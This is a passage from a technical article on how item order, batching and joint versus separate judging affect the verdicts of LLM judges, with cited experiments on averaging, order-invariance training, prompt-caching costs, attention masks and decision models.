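Changing the prompt helped much less. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options reduced its preference for certain positions by about 1%, and asking it to check the options step by step reduced it by 8%. Giving it two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced it by 34%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. For GPT-OSS-20B on the stories, the statistic measuring this preference fell from 151 at low reasoning effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high. These results don't show what would happen with the order of criteria, where the judge also has its earlier scores in context.

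### What nine orders leave

Averaging works less well for a batch of unrelated items, because reshuffling a batch changes an item's slot and the order of its neighbours but not which neighbours it has. Xie and Alanwar grouped the items into batches at random in two different ways, had their five small models judge each batch in nine orders, and compared the majority votes between the two groupings. On harm and science answers, voting over nine orders left 52% to 60% as many flips between the groupings as using one order. For Granite-3.3-8B on science answers, the flip rate fell from 21.9% with one order to 12.4% with nine.

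Averaging scores over m independent orders divides the variance due to slot and order by m, but the flip rate falls only in proportion to its square root. Averaging over nine orders would therefore leave about a third of the flips, even if the choice of neighbours had no effect.

The choice of neighbours does have an effect, and it is the same in every order of the batch. If it accounts for a share v of the variance from context, then

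share of flips left ≈ √(v + (1 − v)/m)

In the voting experiment, v was 0.17 on average. The table compares this approximation with Xie and Alanwar's measurements.

| Orders | Averaged scores, v = 0 | Averaged scores, v = 0.17 | Majority votes, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 58% | 67% | 71–76% |
| 5 | 45% | 58% | 60–69% |
| 9 | 33% | 51% | 52–60% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 41% | not measurable |

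Under Xie and Alanwar's model, majority-vote decisions would still differ between two groupings for about 4.5% to 8.9% of all items, however many times someone reshuffles the same batches.

Majority voting also leaves more flipped decisions than averaging the scores, because it discards how close each verdict was. Suppose a comment counts as harmful above a probability of 0.5, and three orders give 0.55, 0.52 and 0.10. The vote is two to one for harmful, although two of the verdicts were almost even and the third was clearly against. The average is 0.39, which gives the opposite decision. Changing the 0.52 to 0.49 would reverse the vote but lower the average by only 0.01.

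Under Xie and Alanwar's model, if the choice of neighbours had no effect, voting over nine orders would leave 42% to 45% of flips, and averaging the scores would leave 34% to 37%. In the experiment, averaging the probabilities left 49% to 60%, hardly better than voting. Neither method removes the effect of the neighbours. These language models also often give probabilities close to 0 or 1, which probably matters because averaging such probabilities is almost the same as counting votes.

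Drawing new batches for each repetition makes better use of the same number of calls than reshuffling fixed batches, because it also changes which items are judged together. *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking* (2025) varies both the order and the grouping of passages in document search. It reports that scoring passages in batches greatly increases the benefit of repeating and combining the model's judgments.

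Averaging over different batches can't remove an effect that batching has in general. Xie and Alanwar placed each item in 15 random batches and compared the majority verdict with the model's verdict on the item alone. The two verdicts differed for 8.4% to 17.8% of items, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% when they used a single batch. When Gemma-4-E4B judged harm, about half of the disagreement arose because it flagged fewer comments overall in batches than alone.

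However, the majority verdict from the batches is sometimes better than the verdict on the item alone. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, it matched the human label in more than half of the cases where the two verdicts differed. Averaging over batches gives a more stable estimate of what the model decides in a typical batch, which may not be what the user wants.

Repeated rounds also quickly eliminate the saving from batching. If a batch costs 20% as much as separate queries, as in Pipal and colleagues' example, five rounds cost the same as separate queries and nine cost 80% more.

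### Training a scorer to ignore the order

Frohmann and colleagues tried to avoid these repeated costs by training the model to give the same scores in any order. They treat a score as the sum of two parts:

score in one order = average over all orders + deviation in this order

Suppose a model scores a passage 1.9, 1.5 and 2.0 in the only three possible orders. The average across orders is 1.8, and the scores deviate from it by +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2. Permutation averaging estimates this average by scoring the passage many times in different orders. Frohmann and colleagues instead train the model to make the deviations smaller, so that one order is enough.

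During training, the model scores the same passages in two random orders. Write s₁ and s₂ for a passage's two scores, s̄ for their average and t for its target score, which by default comes from the untrained version of the same model. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the passages:

(s₁ − t)² + λ × [(s₁ − s̄)² + (s₂ − s̄)²] / 2

The first term keeps the score close to the target. The second penalises disagreement between the orders, and λ sets the size of the penalty. For example, suppose the target is 2.0, the two scores are 2.1 and 1.5, and λ is 5, the value used for document search. The first term is 0.01 and the penalty is 5 × 0.09 = 0.45, for a total of 0.46. If both scores were 1.8, the total would be 0.04, although the first score would be further from the target. Without the first term, the model could avoid any penalty by giving every passage the same score,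 which would be useless.

Frohmann and colleagues tested this on three tasks with Qwen3-4B. For document search, the table shows how much the sets of kept passages overlap between orders. In question answering, a second model answers from the five highest-scoring passages, and the table shows how often its answer changes. In response ranking, the scores determine a chosen and a rejected answer for training another model, and the table shows how often this pair changes.

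| Scorer | Orders averaged | Overlap of kept passages | Changed answers | Changed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1 | 0.439 | 22.1% | 87.7% |
| Untrained | 10 | 0.707 | 15.7% | 63.6% |
| Trained without the penalty | 1 | 0.656 | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Trained with the penalty | 1 | 0.835 | 12.5% | 66.1% |

On two of the three tasks, the scorer trained with the penalty was more stable with a single order than the untrained scorer was when averaged over ten orders. On the third task, response ranking, averaging the untrained scorer over ten orders was slightly more stable. The penalty mattered, since 86.9% of pairs still changed after training without it, almost as many as before training.

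Much of the penalised scorer's advantage over averaging comes from comparing a trained scorer with an untrained one. When Frohmann and colleagues averaged ten orders from the scorer trained without the penalty, the overlap in document search rose to 0.869, higher than the penalised scorer's result with one order. Averaging ten orders from the penalised scorer raised the overlap to 0.950. Training therefore reduces the need for averaging, but averaging still improves the results.

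Training the main document-search scorer took about 90 GPU-hours, after which each batch needs only one pass. The method requires access to the model's weights, so users of a closed model can't apply it themselves. It also trains the model for a particular kind of scoring, whereas reshuffling a prompt requires neither training nor access to the weights.

### Reading order without earlier verdicts

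The model's own earlier verdicts can't cause the order effect in Frohmann and colleagues' experiments, because the program reads every grade from a ready-made answer with "Grade: 0" as the placeholder for each passage. When the model grades the second passage, the first is already marked zero, whatever grade the model favoured for it.

The question-answering task gives the clearest evidence about reading order, because all ten passages fit in one prompt and reshuffling doesn't change which passages appear together. Between two random orders, the untrained model reversed the ranking of 22.4% of passage pairs, compared with 9.6% after training with the penalty. So reading order can substantially change a model's scores even if it has written no verdicts.

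A passage that moves down the prompt also moves down the answer, where more zeros come before its grade, so the result doesn't quite isolate the effect of reading order. It also doesn't show how much a model's own verdicts would add to the effect. A scorer trained this way might still be sensitive to order if it had to write its grades one by one, because its training never included grades that varied with the order.

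Some evidence suggests that earlier grades may affect later scores. When Frohmann and colleagues replaced every "Grade: 0" with "Grade: 3" in document search, the untrained model's ranking quality fell from 0.369 to 0.201 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The share of passage pairs whose ranking reversed between orders rose from 29.8% to 38.6%. The grades changed the scores even though they were identical for every passage and contained no information about any of them. In a list the model writes itself, the earlier grades vary, and reshuffling changes which of them come before a given item.

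## Asking for each judgment separately

Reshuffling averages out part of the influence that items and verdicts have on one another. A separate query for each judgment removes the influence of both the other items' text and their verdicts, because its prompt contains only the instructions, one item and one question. The item also has no position in a list that could change. If a program grades a pile of exam answers this way, shuffling the pile changes only the order in which the program sends the queries, which isn't part of any prompt.

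This holds only if the calls are truly separate. If the prompt calls a student's text "answer 12", its place in the list is still visible, and if a chat keeps its earlier turns, the earlier verdicts are still in context. Making one call per student and asking for six scores in each keeps the students separate, but each score can still influence the next.

### What separate queries leave unsolved

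A judgment made without influence from the others can still be wrong. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 confused criteria even when Hu and colleagues asked for one score at a time, and some halo effect remained when Sunkavalli's judges scored each skill in a separate call.

Separate verdicts can also depend on trivial details of the prompt. Xie and Alanwar had models judge comments one at a time, then renamed the key that identifies the comment. This changed 24.2% of decisions for the very small Qwen3-1.7B, about as many as batching did (24.0%). For Qwen3-8B, the new key changed only 1.1% of decisions, while batching changed 12.8%. Separate queries therefore help Qwen3-8B much more than Qwen3-1.7B.

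A model's confidence can still be poorly calibrated when each judgment has its own query. The probability of a "yes" no longer depends on earlier answers, but the model can still give a probability of 0.99 to verdicts that are right 80% of the time. The probability from a separate query can also differ from the marginal confidence from a list, which averages over all the earlier answers the model might write, whereas a separate query includes none.

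Finally, separate answers about related labels may not fit together. The consistent judge in the two-tag example gave each tag an overall probability of 0.6, and its answers contained both tags 48% of the time and exactly one 24%. If a program samples the two tags in separate calls with the same probabilities, each tag is as common as before, but the program gets both tags only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and exactly one 48% of the time, twice as often as the judge did.

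Always taking the more probable answer removes this random disagreement, but a model might still accept two mutually exclusive labels, or accept "vaccination" and reject "public health". A program can catch such contradictions with fixed rules, but not settle cases where two labels usually go together without having to.

### The price of a stored prefix

The usual objection to separate queries is the cost of repeating the instructions in every call. Prompt caching reduces this cost. The provider stores its computations for the start of a prompt (the prefix) and charges less for those tokens when a later prompt begins with the same text.

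Xie and Alanwar give formulas for the cost per item. Let S be the length of the shared instructions, L the length of an item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal input price. Measured in full-price input tokens, the costs are

separate query with a cached prefix: cS + L

batch without a cache: S/k + L

batch with a cached prefix: cS/k + L

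Take instructions of 2,000 tokens, items of 200 tokens, batches of 25, and cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price.

| Method | Calculation | Cost per item |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, no cache | 2,000 + 200 | 2,200 |
| Separate, cached | 0.1 × 2,000 + 200 | 400 |
| Batch of 25, no cache | 2,000/25 + 200 | 280 |
| Batch of 25, cached | 0.1 × 2,000/25 + 200 | 208 |

Batching cuts the input bill by 87% when neither method uses a cache and by 48% when both do. Separate queries with a cache cost 43% more than batches without one. They would be cheaper if c, the price of cached input as a fraction of the normal price, were below 1/k, which is 0.04 here. When cached input costs a tenth of the normal price, the two break even at ten items per batch.

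The formulas leave out output tokens and the one-time cost of storing the prefix. If every verdict also took 20 output tokens at five times the input price, each row would rise by 100. The cached separate queries would then cost 62% more than the cached batches, instead of 92% more.

Caching works only if all the shared text comes before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts ended with the request for an answer, so they would need reordering. Anthropic, and OpenAI from GPT-5.6 on, charge at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, but the minimum prefix length for caching ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens, so 2,000 tokens of instructions would be too short for some models. People who run a model on their own servers can reuse a prefix of any length with almost no extra computation, which reduces a separate query in the example to the equivalent of about 200 tokens.

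In practice, asking for each judgment in a separate call raises the cost by less than the number of calls suggests. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three LLM judges apply rubrics to 1,021 texts, once with all of a text's criteria in one call and once with a separate call for each criterion. Separate calls required 4.9 times as many calls but cost only 1.82 times as much for GPT-5.6 Luna, 1.79 times for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 1.23 times for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The main reason is that the judges wrote reasoning and an explanation for every criterion under both methods, and this output made up most of the cost.

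Caching also reduced the cost of separate calls, which for GPT-5.6 Luna would otherwise have been 2.36 times that of joint calls. The prompts put the criterion before the text, so the cache couldn't reuse the text for the next criterion. Putting the text first would allow this and could save more, but the model would then process the text before the criterion.

### Image questions with conflicting criteria

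The software behind these runs, which Rao and Callison-Burch present in *Autorubric* (2026), makes one call per criterion by default to keep the judge from conflating different qualities. Three comparisons help show whether this improves judgments.

In *Multi-Crit*, Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave judges an image, a question about it and two answers. The judges chose the better answer on each of several criteria, such as completeness or factual accuracy. The 425 prompts had 1,425 human verdicts, and for 315 of the prompts, the answer people preferred depended on the criterion. Four models judged each criterion in a separate call, then all of a prompt's criteria in one call. The joint call included an instruction not to let one judgment influence another.

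The table shows two measures, first for separate judging and then for joint judging. Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human ones. The trade-off score covers only prompts where the human verdicts favor different answers on different criteria. It is the share of these prompts where the judge also favors different answers on at least one pair of conflicting criteria, even if its preferences are the reverse of the human ones.

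| Judge | Open-ended: accuracy | Open-ended: trade-off score | Reasoning: accuracy | Reasoning: trade-off score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.6 → 64.9% | 66.0 → 38.8% | 69.8 → 63.2% | 84.4 → 58.7% |
| GPT-5 | 68.5 → 70.4% | 62.6 → 60.7% | 77.4 → 79.6% | 78.9 → 82.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.7 → 68.8% | 64.6 → 58.7% | 80.9 → 75.6% | 83.5 → 77.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.7 → 67.1% | 66.5 → 62.6% | 73.1 → 71.0% | 75.9 → 56.9% |

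Joint judging lowered the trade-off score in seven of the eight comparisons. In one example, the question asked for a man's age as a single ten-year bracket. The first answer gave "30s" but also mentioned "period attire" that wasn't in the picture, and the second gave a range across two decades. In separate calls, o4-mini correctly preferred the first answer for completeness and the second for factual accuracy. In the joint call, it preferred the first on both, and it justified its factual accuracy judgment with a complaint about completeness, that the second answer had broken the instruction about the age bracket.

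The trade-off score exaggerates the benefit of separate calls, however, because random mistakes can raise it. If people preferred one answer on two criteria and the other on two more, a judge that chose at random on each criterion would score 87.5%. A stricter measure is the percentage of conflicting pairs of criteria in which the judge gets both right. Joint judging lowered this percentage for GPT-4o, from 44.9% to 26.4% on open-ended questions and from 55.2% to 34.5% on reasoning. It raised GPT-5's percentage by five points on both.

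A tendency to prefer the same answer throughout can be useful, because one answer is sometimes better on every criterion. On the open-ended prompts, where this was true of 31%, three of the four models got all of a prompt's criteria right more often when they judged them together. On the reasoning prompts, where it was true of only 13.5%, three of the four did so less often. Xiong and colleagues selected prompts with conflicts, so joint judging would probably do less harm on an ordinary set of answers.

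They attribute the lower trade-off scores to autoregressive generation, which makes each verdict depend on the earlier ones. This is plausible, but the joint prompt also shows the judge all the criteria descriptions at once. The comparison didn't vary the order of the criteria, so it doesn't isolate an order effect.

### Whole rubrics and single criteria

Rao and Callison-Burch ran a larger comparison with newer models. They used 1,021 texts that needed 5,003 judgments. The texts came in nine sets, including chemistry answers, chatbot replies and essays by learners of English. Joint judging clearly changed accuracy in four of the 27 combinations of judge and set, raising it in two and lowering it in two.

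Both gains were on the learners' essays, where GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose by 5.9 points and Gemini 3.8 Flash's by 6.1. The judges had been too strict on these essays, and seeing the whole rubric made these two slightly less strict. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores averaged 1.28 levels below the human scores with separate calls and 1.05 below with joint calls. Its accuracy rose from 13.2% to 30.6% for syntax but fell from 44.6% to 32.6% for cohesion. On the other eight sets together, joint judging changed each judge's accuracy by between −0.7 and +1.2 points, which could be chance.

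As with batches of unrelated items, many verdicts changed even though accuracy was similar. Rao and Callison-Burch also sent the joint requests for 106 of the texts a second time, to see how much the verdicts changed with an identical prompt.

| Judge | Verdicts changed, separate against joint | Verdicts changed, joint repeated | Excess on the repeated texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.3% | 13.8% | 9.5 points |
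| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 11.6% | 7.4% | 3.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 22.6% | 12.1% | 10.3 points |

More than half of the apparent effect of joint judging is therefore ordinary variation between runs. The excess over that variation was still statistically significant for all three judges. Without the repeat, GPT-5.6 Luna's 24.3% would look like a very large effect.

Even the excess isn't purely an order effect. The joint prompts contained the other criteria and longer instructions. Rao and Callison-Burch also ran them eight days after the separate ones, so a model update could have changed some verdicts. To isolate order, they would have had to resend the same joint request with the criteria rearranged.

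### One overall score or many small ones

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, compares ways of grading essays, biology answers and other open-ended work. One method asks the judge about each required element in a separate yes/no call and adds up the results. The paper recommends giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score instead.

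They tested this alternative on 48 biology answers, each with 1 to 22 required elements, and on 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Biology: one score | Biology: call per element | DNA orders: one score | DNA orders: call per element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
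| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

On biology, separate calls helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle to track many requirements at once. Apart from Claude 3.5 Haiku's improvement, the biology differences are small for a test with 48 answers. On the DNA orders, all five models did worse with separate calls.

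Another method, criteria decomposition, did worse than a single score in all ten combinations of model and task. On a test of whether chatbots had complied with harmful requests, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5%. But this method also used a language model to split the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program to choose their weights using artificial examples. The extra error could come from the new criteria or weights.

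These results don't measure an order effect, because the single-score method produces only one number, with no earlier scores to influence it. They are a reason not to assume that a grade made of many small judgments is more accurate than one overall judgment. They don't show whether someone who needs all the small judgments should ask for them together.

### Is the verdict on an item alone the right reference?

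When a model judges an item differently in a batch than alone, the batch verdict is not necessarily a mistake. The two verdicts often differ even after a majority vote over fifteen batches, and a difference in strictness explains only part of this. When Xie and Alanwar adjusted the cutoff so that batches gave as many positive decisions as single-item judging, the share of items with different verdicts fell only from 8.4–17.8% to 7.9–13.5%.

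With the same adjustment, they compared single-item judging with one more batch. The single-item verdict differed from the majority verdict of thirteen batches for 10.4% of items on average, and the verdict from another random batch differed from such a majority for 11.0%. By this measure, judging an item alone departs from the majority about as often as judging it in any one batch.

Single-item verdicts don't consistently match the human labels better than batched verdicts do. In one combination of model and task, when the majority verdict from the batches differed from the single-item verdict, the majority verdict matched the human label 83% of the time. Wanting separable verdicts is a good reason to judge items alone, but doing so won't necessarily make the verdicts more accurate.

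The choice between separate and batched judgments can also affect some groups more than others. In an earlier experiment by Xie and Alanwar, Gemma-4-E4B flagged 58% of comments that targeted a race when it judged them one at a time, but 35% when it judged them in batches. GLM-4-9B flagged more of them in batches.

### When the other items help

The best argument for judging items together is that the extra context can be useful. In Pipal and colleagues' study, seeing other tweets seemed to help models distinguish between topics. Chains of classifiers often beat independent ones because one label can help predict a related one. A teacher who has read the whole class's answers may also have a better idea of what a middling answer looks like.

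In Xie and Alanwar's tests, batches also helped the four larger models rank harmful comments above harmless ones, because judging comments one at a time produced many ties. Ties lower AUROC. Suppose a judge puts 80% of harmful comments at level 2 and the rest at level 3, and 80% of harmless comments at level 2 and the rest at level 1. A random harmful comment then ties with a random harmless one 64% of the time, and AUROC is 0.68. If only 60% of each group were at level 2, AUROC would be 0.82.

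This advantage didn't carry over reliably to a task with student answers, where batching changed the larger models' AUROC by between −0.021 and +0.035. Using the probabilities of the five levels, instead of only the level that the model writes, might also break many of the ties without a batch.

A compromise is to put the same few graded examples in every separate prompt. The judge can then compare each item with the examples, and because these are the same for every item, the verdicts remain separable. The examples can also go in the cached prefix. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch tested this on 819 yes/no judgments of chemistry answers, with one call per criterion. Adding five examples raised Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy from 78.0% to 80.7%, correcting 54 judgments but making 32 correct ones wrong. Even five well-chosen examples can't show the judge everything that a full class of answers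 would, and poorly chosen ones could bias every verdict in the same direction.

### Hiding items from each other in one pass

An attention mask can also keep items separate within one prompt. The mask controls which other tokens a language model can use when it processes a token. A standard mask hides only later tokens, but a block mask can also hide the other items. The model can then process the twelfth exam answer using the shared instructions and that answer's own text, but not the first eleven answers.

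For a verdict to be separable, the items must be hidden from each other, and the verdict must have access only to the instructions and its own item. Without the second condition, a model writing an ordinary list of verdicts could still base each one on all the items and all the earlier verdicts. Xie and Alanwar explain that some earlier masks have this gap.

The item's token position must not reveal its slot either. Models number the tokens they process and use these numbers in their calculations. In the cost example, the first item would start at token 2,001 and the twelfth at token 4,201. To make the slots equivalent, every item must start at the same token number, and its key and verdict must not depend on the slot.

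| Design | Earlier verdicts can influence a verdict | Other items' texts can influence a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list | yes | yes |
| Ready-made answer with placeholders | no | yes |
| Mask between items only | yes | yes |
| Mask around each item and its verdict | no | no |
| Separate queries | no | no |

(The ready-made answer is the one Frohmann and colleagues used.)

Xie and Alanwar cite two recent examples of masks that keep items apart. Bito and colleagues (2026) use one to rerank lists of recommendations, and Glavas and colleagues (2026) use one for parallel decoding, which means writing several pieces of text at once. With the full mask, the model does the same calculation for each item as in a separate query, apart from rounding errors. The model therefore needs no new training, but its verdicts have all the weaknesses of separate verdicts, including the ties.

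In the example, one masked pass over 25 items processes 2,000 + 25 × 200 = 7,000 tokens, whereas 25 separate queries without a cache process 55,000. If the server caches the prefix, the separate queries also process only 7,000 tokens, so masking reduces the number of calls more than the amount of computation. Masking also requires control over how the model runs, which users of a commercial API normally don't have.

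### Reading every label at one step

When a model tags a single text, reading all the tags' probabilities before it writes any of them can stop earlier verdicts from influencing later ones. In *Koa-decision*, Dai, Pentyala and colleagues (2026) add as many as 500 special tokens to a model's vocabulary, each able to stand for one label. The prompt describes each label and assigns it a token. Dai and colleagues keep shuffling these assignments during training, so the model has to use the descriptions instead of memorising what each token means.

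The program then reads the scores of these tokens at a single step and ignores the rest of the vocabulary. If only one label can apply, the program picks the most probable one. This gave 85.5% accuracy on a company's task of routing customer requests, and took about half a second per request. If several labels can apply, Dai and colleagues train the model to spread its probability over all the correct ones, and the program keeps every label whose probability is high enough.

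The model writes no list, so no tag can influence another by being written first. If the prompt contains only one text, neighbouring texts can't influence the result either. But the label descriptions still come in some order, so reading order could matter. The method also gives no probability that two labels apply together, so it can't represent the dependence in the two-tag example.

The labels also still have to share a fixed total probability. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the correct labels, each gets 0.50 when two apply but only 0.25 when four do. A threshold of 0.3 would select both labels in the first case and none in the second. Dai and colleagues don't report how they choose which labels to keep, so it is hard to judge how well they deal with this problem.

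Decision models can avoid the problem by giving every label its own yes/no probability. A decision model takes a text and a set of questions in one request and returns a probability for each permitted answer, without writing any text. Rao and Callison-Burch compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with their three LLM judges. Each decision model was significantly less accurate than an LLM judge in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, whether the LLM judges assessed the labels jointly or separately. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much.

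A decision model receives all the questions in the same request, although it doesn't write one verdict before another. Rao and Callison-Burch didn't test whether one question affects the answer to another. Anyone with access to such a model could check by sending the same questions in a different order, and then one at a time.
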